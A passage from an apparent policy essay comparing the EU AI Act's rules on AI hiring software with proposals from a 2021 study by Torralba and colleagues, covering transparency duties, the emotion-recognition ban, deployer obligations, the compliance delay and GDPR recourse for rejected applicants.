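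| Diversity in programming and evaluation | Makers must examine their data for bias; no rule on who does the programming | No |
| Joint work by engineers, philosophers and theologians | None | No |

Since 2 August 2026, one transparency duty has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This helps applicants who chat with a recruitment bot, but not those whose CVs are filtered by software they never interact with. The Act has also, since February 2025, banned most software that infers emotions at work, and the European Commission reads the ban as covering job interviews. Torralba and his co-authors had called such interview software disturbing in their 2021 study.

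The Act is weaker than Torralba's plan on independence, because the makers of hiring software will check their own work. But it gives the authorities much more power, since they can remove a system and impose fines. It also closes a gap that he doesn't discuss. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company repurposing someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a maker. An employer who set a general chatbot to rank CVs couldn't simply blame the chatbot's developer.

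The delay probably won't improve anything. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only gives the EU more time. Torralba would probably find the requirements too few, but he has the same reason to be disappointed, because the delay doesn't settle who should check these systems or how.

Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely on equality law and on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The 2021 study recommends the privacy law as more efficient, because it restricts decisions made entirely by machine and gives people some claim to human intervention and an explanation. The study also asks whether it is enough for a human to approve whatever the software suggests, which would leave applicants with very little protection.

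Someone from group B could use that law to ask about her own rejection, but she wouldn't learn that the filter had accepted 40 people from one group and 20 from the other, because those figures concern other applicants. Torralba and his colleagues propose that employers publish these figures, which neither the privacy law nor the AI Act requires.
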